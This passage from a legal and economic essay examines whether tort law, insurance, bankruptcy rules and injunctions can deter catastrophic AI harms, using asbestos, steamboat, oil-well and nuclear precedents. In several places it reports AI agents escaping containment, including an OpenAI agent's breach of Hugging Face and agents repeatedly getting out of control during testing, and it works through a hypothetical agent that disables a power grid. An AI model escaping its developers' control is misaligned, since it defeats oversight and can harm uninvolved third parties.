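| *Garcia*, from death to settlement | 22 months | 6.1 | 69 times |
| *Borel*, from lawsuit to appellate ruling | 47 months | 13.1 | 8,500 times |

The estimated doubling time is fairly solid, but nobody knows whether the trend will last long enough for the bottom row to mean much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the time horizons themselves were less certain. If the doubling time were 10% longer, time horizons would still grow 47-fold over the 22 months of *Garcia*.

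Time horizons measure skill at software tasks and give little direct guidance on what care the law should require. A broad ruling, such as one requiring developers to contain their tests, could stay useful through many doublings in time horizons. *MacPherson* has lasted more than a century because it stated a general principle. But a ruling that one set of tests was adequate for one model could be out of date before an appeal ended. Ball says developers were already updating their models' weights almost weekly in 2025, and notes that legislators have the same problem. Some legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered them.

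### Settlements and secrecy

Resolving a case quickly does not help case law develop if the case sets no precedent, as happened in *Garcia*. Even a trial would not have set a binding precedent, because trial courts' decisions do not bind other courts.

Companies often have more to lose from a precedent than claimants have to gain from one. Suppose a family has a 60% chance of winning $10 million from a developer. If the family wins on appeal, the developer will also have to pay $200 million to other people with similar claims. Refusing to settle costs the developer an expected $126 million (0.6 × $210 million), while the family's claim is worth an expected $6 million. A settlement anywhere between those figures leaves both sides better off, but gives the other victims no precedent to rely on. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would make this worse in one respect, because a larger possible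 award gives the developer a stronger reason to settle.

Asbestos makers used settlements to prevent further lawsuits long before *Borel*. In 1933 Johns-Manville, the largest of them, agreed to pay $30,000, less than $3,000 per worker, to settle eleven workers' lawsuits on condition that their lawyer promised not to bring any more. *Borel*, the appellate ruling that exposed the industry to liability, came forty years later.

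Confidentiality can also hide the facts. Companies usually hand over internal documents under a court order that restricts who may see them, and if the case settles before trial, the public may never read them. Paul Brodeur's 1985 book about the asbestos industry described how executives concealed the dangers for more than 40 years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). A developer's test logs could be just as informative as those executives' files. Other companies could learn from them how an agent escaped, or a later claimant could learn that the developer had seen the same failure before.

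Some settlements do influence other companies. A US agency sued iTutorGroup, whose hiring software screened out older applicants, and the case settled. Jamison and Chelle think the case still made clear that employers remain responsible for what their software does. But no court decided the point, so a company that disagrees can argue it again in the next case.

*Borel* reached judgment partly because there were so many defendants. Four of the eleven manufacturers settled for a combined $20,902.20, and the judge ruled in favour of a fifth, but the other six fought on and lost. A claim over an AI agent may have only one defendant, which can end the case before judgment by settling.

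Legislatures can reduce the secrecy of settlements. Since 1990, Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and it does not enforce private agreements that do so. A similar rule for AI incidents would make the facts available even when the parties settle, but the settlement would still not create a precedent.

### Judging a young field in hindsight

Fathom, a nonprofit that supports independent private oversight of AI developers, sees a different problem with cases that do reach a jury. A juror who is not an expert would have to decide whether a company acted reasonably ten years earlier, when it was choosing tests and safeguards in a "very messy and very nascent field". By the time of the trial, the field will have changed so much that the verdict is unlikely to help companies decide what to do next.

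Hindsight also distorts judgment of risk. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Others received similar evidence but learned that a flood had happened, and most of them thought the city had been negligent not to take the precautions. Jurors who had lived through an AI disaster would probably find it even harder to imagine how unlikely it once seemed.

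Courts can limit the problem by letting companies show what was known when they sold a product. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), a man who had worked in a shipyard from 1941 to 1976 sued asbestos makers for failing to warn him. California's Supreme Court let the makers show the jury what scientists had known when the asbestos was sold. A lawyer for one of the makers told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that a ruling for the worker would have led companies to issue too many warnings. An AI developer could use its own dated records to show what was known when it released a model, including the safety plans and model reports that California now requires it to publish.

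Judging companies only by what people knew at the time creates the opposite risk, because a company could rely on the reassuring 1945 survey or avoid doing research. In *Borel*, the court addressed this by holding manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must "keep abreast of scientific knowledge" and test its own product, doing more research when the dangers are greater. That standard suits frontier AI well, since developers are often the only people able to run the tests. It helps much less when experts disagree about which tests would have revealed the danger.

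Fathom's point about outdated verdicts is harder to answer, because a verdict still concerns an old system even when *Anderson* makes it fairer to the company.

### Disasters that had a warning

Courts can learn from smaller incidents and borrow rules from other industries, so the first AI disaster need not be the first relevant case. A case about a car established that manufacturers owe a duty of care to people who didn't buy directly from them, and a case about tugs without radios established that an entire industry's usual practice can be negligent. The history of older industries also provides evidence on whether courts usually decide the relevant case before a disaster happens.

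Judges had many chances to learn from steam boilers, which exploded often on American steamboats and killed thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century. In 1838 Congress made lawsuits easier by treating an explosion as sufficient evidence of negligence unless the owner could rebut it. The same law required inspections, but they were lax. Explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress created a stronger system of federal inspectors, boiler tests and licensed engineers. Historians generally credit the 1852 law with making steamboats safer, though in 1865 the boilers of the overloaded *Sultana* exploded in a disaster that killed more than a thousand people.

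A boiler at a New York paper mill exploded in 1864 and wrecked a neighbour's buildings. The state's highest court did not decide the neighbour's claims until 1873. It refused to impose strict liability and ruled for the boiler's manufacturers, who had no contract with him. Judges had seen many explosions by then, but their rulings gave manufacturers little reason to build safer boilers.

In aviation, disaster has sometimes followed a warning too quickly for any court to rule in between. In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew open over Ontario, but the crew landed safely and nobody died. US investigators recommended changes to the door within weeks, but the regulator relied on the manufacturer to make them voluntarily. In March 1974 the same weakness brought down another DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. To prevent the second crash, a court would have had to rule within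 21 months. The investigators' recommendations came much sooner but still failed because nobody had to follow them.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, in March 2019. Families of victims of the first crash had already sued Boeing by then. Governments grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. No jury awarded damages over the Ethiopian crash until November 2025, and that jury decided only the amount because Boeing had accepted responsibility.

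The World Trade Center case is the most extreme. A jury reached its verdict on the 1993 bombing in 2005, four years after terrorists destroyed the buildings by a different method.

These selected examples leave out disasters that never happened because a lawsuit made a company more careful. Car design suggests that such cases exist where accidents are frequent. But in the aviation cases, quick learning depended on investigators and regulators. Congress has barred claimants from using the US accident board's reports as evidence in damages suits, which lets the board explain a crash without deciding who should pay.

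### What the 2026 incidents could show

The breach of Hugging Face is the best available test of whether case law on AI can develop as it did for car design. Disputes over escaped agents may well recur, since OpenAI has repeatedly lost control of its agents during testing. OpenAI, its main victim Hugging Face and the courts all survived the breach. It is still unclear whether the breach will lead to a judgment, public facts and a change in conduct before something worse happens.

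California's suit against OpenAI will reach an appellate ruling in autumn 2030 if it takes as long as *Borel* did. A trial court could order changes much earlier, but its decision would not bind other developers.

If a court ruled on what careful containment requires and developers outside the case then changed their practices, that would be evidence that case law can learn in time. California requires developers to publish safety plans, so researchers could check for such changes by comparing plans from before and after the ruling. Changes made before the ruling would be weaker evidence, because the breach embarrassed the whole industry and a developer might tighten its tests without any threat from a court. A settlement that bound only OpenAI might make that company safer but would leave its rivals without a rule. If another agent escaped in the same way and did far more damage while the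 first case was still on appeal, the courts would have been too slow.

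## Who pays when the damage exceeds what a company owns

A ruling against an AI developer is worth little to the victims if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it owns too little to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how being judgment-proof affects the care a company takes and the insurance it buys.

### Why a $50 billion developer declines a $60 million precaution

The hypothetical AI agent from earlier sections has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of disabling a power grid and causing $200 billion in losses. A precaution costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. Suppose courts would award the full $200 billion under strict liability, but the developer owns only $50 billion and has no insurance. The precaution saves it

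(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $50 billion = $25 million a year

so it declines, although the precaution would spare society $100 million a year in expected losses. The saving reaches $60 million only if the developer has $120 billion to lose.

Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive to take the precaution than strict liability does, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the $5 billion company, because the precaution saves the developer its whole expected payment instead of half. Shavell showed that a company therefore starts taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence. In the grid example, the precaution pays for itself once the developer has $60 billion, provided courts accept it as reasonable care.

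| Developer's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Is the $60 million precaution worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million | No |
| $60 billion | $30 million | $60 million | Just, under negligence only |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Under negligence only |
| $120 billion | $60 million | $120 million | Under negligence, and just under strict liability |
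| $200 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Yes |

A developer with limited assets may also keep an agent on the market when it does more harm than good. This agent earns $120 million a year. Under strict liability, a developer with $50 billion in assets that skips the precaution expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and keep the other $70 million. A developer that could pay in full would expect to lose money on the agent and would withdraw it.

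Insurance could close the gap. Suppose the developer buys $70 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, and the insurer sets the premium equal to the payout it expects. The precaution then cuts the premium from $70 million to $35 million. With the $25 million that the developer saves on its own account, the total saving is $60 million, just enough to justify the precaution.

But the developer has no financial reason to buy this cover. It expects to lose $50 million a year if it is uninsured, but to spend $120 million if it is insured, whether or not it takes the precaution, because the whole premium goes towards losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell found that a company indifferent to risk would not voluntarily buy liability insurance if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. A company that dislikes risk might, but only if it had enough assets to protect.

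Some economists have argued that a company near bankruptcy might take plenty of care anyway, because a disaster would take any money it hadn't spent on safety. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) replies that sensible owners would pay their spare money to themselves as dividends instead. Even if they left it in the company, the effect would be tiny in the grid example. With the precaution in place, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the developer would have lost the $60 million anyway, which lowers the precaution's real cost by $30,000.

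### How companies keep assets out of reach

Shavell's model takes a company's wealth as given, but companies can arrange their affairs to have less to lose. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which greatly increased liability for spills. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that, as the law approached, Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. They also report that refiners stopped taking legal ownership of oil until it reached their plants, and that a Texas trader offered to own it in transit, and bear the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel.

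Some shippers also prepared to put each tanker into a separate company. The share of ocean-going tankers in US trade that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. The Act cannot explain the whole increase, because most of those years came before it.

The best-known statistical evidence concerns diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a hazard. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that this delay gives companies time to move dangerous tasks to separate firms, which may no longer exist when the claims arrive. They ran a regression on small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to companies' efforts to avoid liability in this way.

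Other explanations fit the same figures. Small firms may have entered hazardous industries on their own, without any large company splitting off work, because bankruptcy would cost them less than it would cost large rivals. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compared US states as they introduced strict liability for toxic pollution, found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, but it did find signs that small firms had specialised in riskier processes.

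A frontier AI developer can't easily turn itself into a shell company, because training a model takes billions of dollars. But it could put its riskiest agent into a subsidiary, license the agent to a small firm, or rent computing power instead of owning data centres. Courts make a parent company pay for a subsidiary's wrongs only in unusual cases.

Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have money at stake and some control over the risk. If a parent company worth $150 billion shared liability for the grid agent, the two companies together could lose the full $200 billion, and the precaution would save them $100 million a year. An investor with no say over testing could do little except demand a higher return.

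Liability can also favour large firms. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, it does so if a company's total number of accidents does not rise as it grows. Safety research might make this true of AI companies, since one good method can protect every copy of a model, but a flaw can also affect every copy.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character.AI, the chatbot company in *Garcia*, was once valued at over $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its platform (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, but the sale still needed court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

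The bid is about 3% of the old valuation. Investors had paid for profits they hoped the company would make later, and a company can't pay damages with profits it hasn't made. A large developer's valuation could shrink in the same way after a disaster, so victims might collect much less than the $50 billion in the grid example. Shareholders would still lose the $50 billion, which gives them a reason to be careful even if none of it reaches the victims.

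After a bankruptcy halts the lawsuits, lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first from the value of those assets, and the costs of the bankruptcy also come before most other debts. Injured people usually share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. In an invented example, if lenders and costs took $12 million of a $32 million sale and the unsecured claims came to $100 million, each claimant would receive 20 cents on the dollar. Any liability insurance could add to these payments, up to the policy's limit.

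Garcia and four other families agreed to settle nine months before the bankruptcy. A family that had already been paid would probably keep the money, but one with an unpaid settlement or an undecided lawsuit would have to join the other creditors.

The buyer in this sort of sale usually takes the business free of old claims. Character.AI says its service will keep running, so the product can survive while the people it allegedly hurt are left with a share of the sale price. Claimants can still sue other defendants. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release people who are not bankrupt from victims' claims without the victims' consent. This gives claimants a good reason to sue a partner with more money, as Garcia did with Google.

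Users' chats are an asset to the buyer, but they are also evidence for the claimants. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to selling them. The company says it will transfer user data to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Families with undecided claims therefore need someone to preserve the minors' records after the business is gone.

### What happened when Texas made oil companies post a bond

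If companies won't buy insurance voluntarily, the law can require it. The best evidence on the effects of such a requirement comes from Texas, where small oil and gas companies often went out of business without plugging their wells, which can then pollute groundwater and leak methane. A 2001 law required every operator to obtain a financial guarantee, usually a bond from a private company that pays if the operator does not. The bond company charges riskier operators more and can refuse the riskiest.

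The requirement took effect for each operator when its annual licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose their start dates. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare companies that already had to post a bond with similar companies that did not yet have to.

Many small companies left the industry. Among the smallest fifth of operators, the share leaving rose from 16.5% the year before to 28.3%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Among the largest fifth, it rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smallest 80% of companies cut their output by about 5%, and larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

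The environment improved as well:

- companies that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells for each lease they had operated
- violations of water protection rules fell by 25%
- blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs

Small operators accounted for the fall in violations. American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully, as the judgment-proof theory predicts, because they already had assets to lose. The figure for blowouts is less certain because it compares statewide totals before and after the law. Boomhower found a 51% fall in blowouts when using Louisiana as a comparison.

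Companies may since have found ways around the rule. Texas set the bond amounts in the early 1990s, and they are now far too low to cover the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Well-funded companies can also sell ageing wells to companies with little money. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023 and found that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some of these sales may have been efficient, since small firms can sometimes keep a poor well producing for longer.

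The Texas evidence strongly supports compulsory cover for small companies and modest, familiar harms. Four fifths of the operators had annual revenue below about $1 million, and bond companies could use records of past accidents when setting prices. AI developers are much larger, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes.

### When insurers reduce risk and when they only spread it

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose the law required the grid agent's developer to insure the full $200 billion. If the insurer could check for the precaution and priced its policy accordingly, the precaution would cut the premium from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer would take it. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same either way, and the precaution would save the developer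 nothing, compared with $25 million if it had no insurance.

Insurers can verify some precautions more easily than others. In Shavell's example of a nuclear power company, an insurer can verify that the company has installed a safety device more easily than it can judge how well the company trains its operators. Similarly, an AI insurer could check that an agent has no connection to the power grid's control systems, but would find it much harder to judge whether staff respond properly to warnings or whether training has made a model reliably honest.

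*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out a test for whether buying insurance will reduce harm overall. The answer depends on how badly companies would behave without insurance, and on whether insurers can improve that behaviour by more than moral hazard worsens it. Limited assets are one cause of bad behaviour, along with competition, overconfidence and the hope of a government bailout. Insurers can respond by inspecting companies, making them bear part of each loss, charging riskier companies more or refusing cover. They can also fund safety research, since a discovery benefits all their customers.

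Critics cite insurers that have done none of this well. Some have set prices too low to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information. Trout accepts that insurers often fail, but thinks they can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers can stop buying from a company that sells a bad product, but people hurt by an escaped AI agent may never have bought anything from its developer.

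Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' disasters, which would give it a reason to check on their safety. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since the developer's own money would still be at risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance but did not fund the paper.

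The plan works only if someone can price the risk. If the insurer believed that the chance of a blackout was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the precaution would reduce the premium for full cover by only $10 million, and the developer would skip it. If the insurer had no competitors, its mistakes would also affect every developer.

Requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets would avoid the need to price the risk, but it would exclude companies that could afford the average cost of their accidents but not the worst case. A $120 billion minimum would leave hardly any AI developers in business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that compulsory insurance can also exclude worthwhile companies with few assets.

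Geistfeld worries about the cost of insuring the same loss twice. Suppose, for example, that an AI product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a customer a $100,000 injury, an expected loss of $10. The customer's health and other policies already cover $80,000 of the injury, at a cost of $8. Under strict liability, the maker insures the whole loss and adds $10 to the price. The customer then pays $18 to insure a $10 risk, and is worse off unless the extra liability brings safety improvements worth at least $8.

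The calculation changes if health insurers can recover their money from the maker and pass the saving on, as they sometimes do. In the grid example, there might be little overlapping coverage to pay for, because many policies cover a business's lost revenue only if its own property is physically damaged. Most of the lost revenue might not be covered by either the businesses' insurance or the maker's.

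### What insurers now cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. For policies that protect directors and professionals, the US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI. A policy without such a clause may cover an AI accident because the insurer did not think to exclude it.

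Insurers worry most about many losses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance of a $10 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all the companies can expect to pay for about ten a year, or $100 million. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and the losses happen only when it fails for everyone, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could bear a $400 million loss at a single company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

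New insurance policies cover smaller and more predictable failures. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform worse than expected. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that such products have grown because insurers can identify the victims and measure the losses fairly easily.

A blackout is harder to insure. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' specialist cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many cyber policies also exclude power grid failures. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although another source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than 0.5% of the $70 billion that the developer in the grid example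 would need.

### How far the nuclear model transfers

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not sell enough cover for the worst possible reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee and a limit on total liability. Nuclear operators have since replaced the government's share with a pool they fund themselves.

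| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Second | The operators of all covered reactors, after the accident | About $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Above the cap | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors in the pool, liability for one accident is capped at a little over $16 billion. The money in the second layer would arrive slowly, because no operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in a year. If the damage exceeds the cap, the Act requires the President to send Congress a plan for compensating the victims and commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary, but it sets no money aside for this.

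The Act also directs claims towards a single source of money. Lawyers call this channelling. The reactor operator's cover pays for anyone who is liable, including the company that built the reactor. After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. In many other countries, the operator is the only company that victims can sue.

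The scheme has worked for a modest accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in connection with the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and nobody has yet had to use the second layer. But the pool might be far too small for an accident like Fukushima. Japanese law sets no limit on an operator's liability, and the operator, Tepco, has paid more than ¥10 trillion (roughly $70 billion) with money the government advanced. The government also took control of the company to keep it in business.

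Channelling would let someone hurt by an AI agent claim against the developer's cover without first working out how to divide blame between the developer, a software firm and a user. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also draws on the rule that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if their security was inadequate, and would apply it to AI companies whose models criminals misuse. But channelling needs an operator to hold liable, and nobody operates every copy of a model whose weights are public.

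The pool would work less well for AI. Six AI developers would have to promise about $2.6 billion each to match the nuclear operators' second layer of coverage, and $20 billion each to reach $120 billion. They would owe the money after an AI disaster, when investors might abandon the whole industry or governments might suspend it, so the surviving developers could struggle to pay for the one that failed.

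The cap is the weakest part of the nuclear scheme to copy. If liability for the grid agent were capped at $16 billion, a developer that paid the whole amount would save only $8 million a year by taking the precaution. It would save even less in a nuclear-style pool, because the other members pay most of the second layer. The developer would contribute $166 million after a disaster, so halving the risk would save it about $83,000 a year, plus up to $250,000 on its premium for the first layer.

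Liability therefore cannot be the main reason that American reactors are safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects them, operators inspect one another through an industry body set up after Three Mile Island, and an accident can destroy a plant worth billions. Kierans and colleagues think the offer of a liability cap could persuade AI companies to accept strict safety standards. This could work if an agency enforced the standards as firmly as the nuclear regulator does. Without such an agency, developers would get the protection of a cap without having to do much in return.

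### Losses a state could pay and losses nobody could

A rich country could pay for the grid failure. $200 billion is about 3% of the roughly $7 trillion the US government spends each year. Congress has acted quickly before. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it limited the airlines' liability to their insurance and created a fund for victims who agreed not to sue the airlines. The fund paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. When insurers then stopped covering terrorism, Congress agreed to share their losses from future attacks.

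Companies can become less careful if they expect a rescue, but a government can limit this by charging for its guarantee based on risk. Suppose the grid agent's developer owns $50 billion, private insurers provide $10 billion, and the government covers the other $140 billion. If the insurers and the government both charge based on risk, the precaution saves the developer $100 million a year, so the developer takes it. If the government charges nothing, or charges everyone the same fee, the precaution saves the developer only $30 million a year.

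Tran doubts that taxpayers should guarantee AI as they do vaccines and nuclear power, because AI's public benefit is less clear. Tran also points out that AI disasters can cross borders. A model built in the United States might cause more damage in a small country than that country could pay for, and Congress would have no duty to compensate the country's citizens. A loss of $10 trillion would be more than the US government spends in a year, so even the United States could pay it only slowly, if at all.

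Nobody could pay for human extinction. By the earlier estimate, the lives lost would be worth $80 quadrillion, about 700 years of the world's current economic output, and nobody would be left to receive the money. A larger fund, a higher insurance limit or a state guarantee could not compensate for a loss of this kind.

Insurance could still help indirectly. An insurer loses no more from extinction than from a disaster that exhausts its policy, so it has no reason to charge for the difference. But it might insist on better containment to avoid a $10 billion payout, which would also make a much worse escape less likely. If the law required insurance and no insurer would sell it, the developer could not go ahead. Punitive damages for near misses might also encourage care, within the limits of what developers can pay.

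Regulation can address these losses more directly because safety rules apply regardless of a developer's wealth. Shavell also suggests criminal penalties, since the threat of prison can influence people who have little money at stake. A court could punish an executive who broke a testing rule, even if no harm had yet occurred. It could also order a developer to stop if someone entitled to request the order learned of the danger in time.

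## Whether courts can stop an irreversible harm before it happens

Damages can't bring back the dead or recover model weights that a developer has published, so a court order is useful against irreversible harms only if it comes in time. Courts can order people to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone, but they usually require proof that the harm is likely and imminent, and experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

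### Injunctions against threatened harm

Lawyers call a suit to prevent a future harm a *quia timet* action, from the Latin for "because he fears". In the English case *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer sued an alkali works that was piling up chemical waste beside the river upstream. The heap would eventually ooze a liquid that could ruin his paper. The judge required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage. He refused an injunction because there was time to keep the liquid out of the river, and someone might find a way to make it harmless, but he left the manufacturer free to sue again.

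American courts have sometimes acted before harm occurred. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company had buried toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois under a state licence. Experts testified that the ground would sink and let chemicals escape. The state's highest court made the company close the site and dig up the waste, although nobody had been hurt. Justice Howard Ryan added that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe.

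*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) relies on a bolder precedent. In the 1940s a coal company in Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused to stop the company because a landslide would kill people only if it hit a passing train. A federal appeals court reversed in 1946 and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

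No court could apply that sentence literally, since running a railway also gambles with human life. The judges also knew how the disaster would happen. Even the trial judge thought the ground would probably slip, and the doubt was about where and when. By contrast, experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe can happen at all.

### How likely the harm must be, and who may sue

The leading federal case on temporary injunctions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off California to protect whales and other marine mammals. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented injury to a marine mammal. The lower courts had granted an injunction because irreparable harm was possible.

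In Winter v. NRDC (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for the Navy. Claimants seeking a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money would be a poor substitute for what the claimant loses. Death qualifies, but the claimant must also prove that it is likely. A 1% chance of killing a million people would not count as likely, even though the expected loss is 10,000 lives.

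The law firm Akin Gump, in *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), concluded that the decision had ended the "sliding scale", under which strong proof on one point could make up for weak proof on another. The federal appeals court for the western states kept part of the scale in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), letting claimants with a less certain legal case get an injunction if the balance of hardships tipped sharply in their favor. They still had to show that irreparable harm was likely, and that requirement leaves federal courts less room for the special precautions Sunstein found them taking against environmental damage.

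A claimant in federal court also needs standing, which means a personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The claimants' fears depended on five separate events. Even if each event had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five would be only

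0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Some claimants had paid to fly abroad and talk in person, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. The Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of injury in some cases, an easier standard to meet. Claims that depend on a long chain of events still fail. In June 2026 an appeals court rejected a challenge by young people to President Trump's orders promoting fossil fuels, because they could "only speculate" that the orders caused the agency actions they feared (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy*, 2026).

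*Clapper* also shows how secrecy can defeat a claim. The claimants could not prove that the government was listening to them because it kept its targets secret. People who fear an AI model may have the same problem if the developer keeps its test results private.

### The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The best-known lawsuits to prevent the end of the world tried to stop a physics experiment, the Large Hadron Collider. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which CERN, a European research organisation, smashes subatomic particles together. In March 2008, six months before it first ran, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to block it. Wagner was a retired radiation safety officer and Sancho a Spanish science writer, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*.

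They alleged that the collisions could destroy the Earth in three ways. A runaway reaction might convert the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. A microscopic black hole might swallow it, or particles called magnetic monopoles might start another runaway reaction. CERN's safety group had reviewed the risks and found no basis for concern.

Wagner and Sancho named CERN as a defendant but based their claim on a US environmental law, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". Two agencies had helped to pay for the collider. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. She ruled that this was too little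 money and control to make the project a major federal action, so she dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Gillmor accepted that the debate concerned more than just physicists but thought it belonged in politics. Even if Wagner and Sancho had won, they would only have delayed the project while officials wrote a report.

In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* because Wagner lacked standing. The court found that a "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury, that the missing report could not cause the destruction of the Earth, and that a ruling against the US government would not have stopped CERN, which Wagner had never properly served with the lawsuit. A group of physicists had also argued that Wagner's injury was not particular to him, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief.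 The judges did not adopt that argument. If they had, nobody could sue over a disaster that would kill everyone, because the injury would not be particular to any one person.

The European suits failed too. CERN's immunity under its treaty with Switzerland blocked a claim in Zurich. The European Court of Human Rights sent a brief email refusing to order a halt and gave no reasons. In Germany, a claimant argued that the government had to protect her life by using its CERN membership to stop the experiment. Johnson's article describes that case as pending, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected it in February 2010. The court held that, however large the feared harm, she had to explain coherently how the collider could cause it, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough.

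The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, so the courts' refusal to stop it did no harm. But none of them held a trial on whether it was safe.

### How Johnson would judge a tiny chance of total loss

Johnson, a law professor, tried to work out how a judge should decide such a case if it got as far as the evidence. Multiplying the probability of the harm by the size of the loss does not settle the question. If the loss of the Earth is infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion risk outweighs any benefit, but if the risk is exactly zero, so is the expected loss. Physicists had said there was "no risk of any significance", which could mean either no risk or a very small one.

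Finite numbers are little better. The judge Richard Posner had estimated the value of an earlier American collider using $2.1 billion of benefits, $1.7 billion of costs, and a 1 in 10 million yearly chance, over ten years, of a $500 trillion loss:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − $0.5 billion = −$0.1 billion

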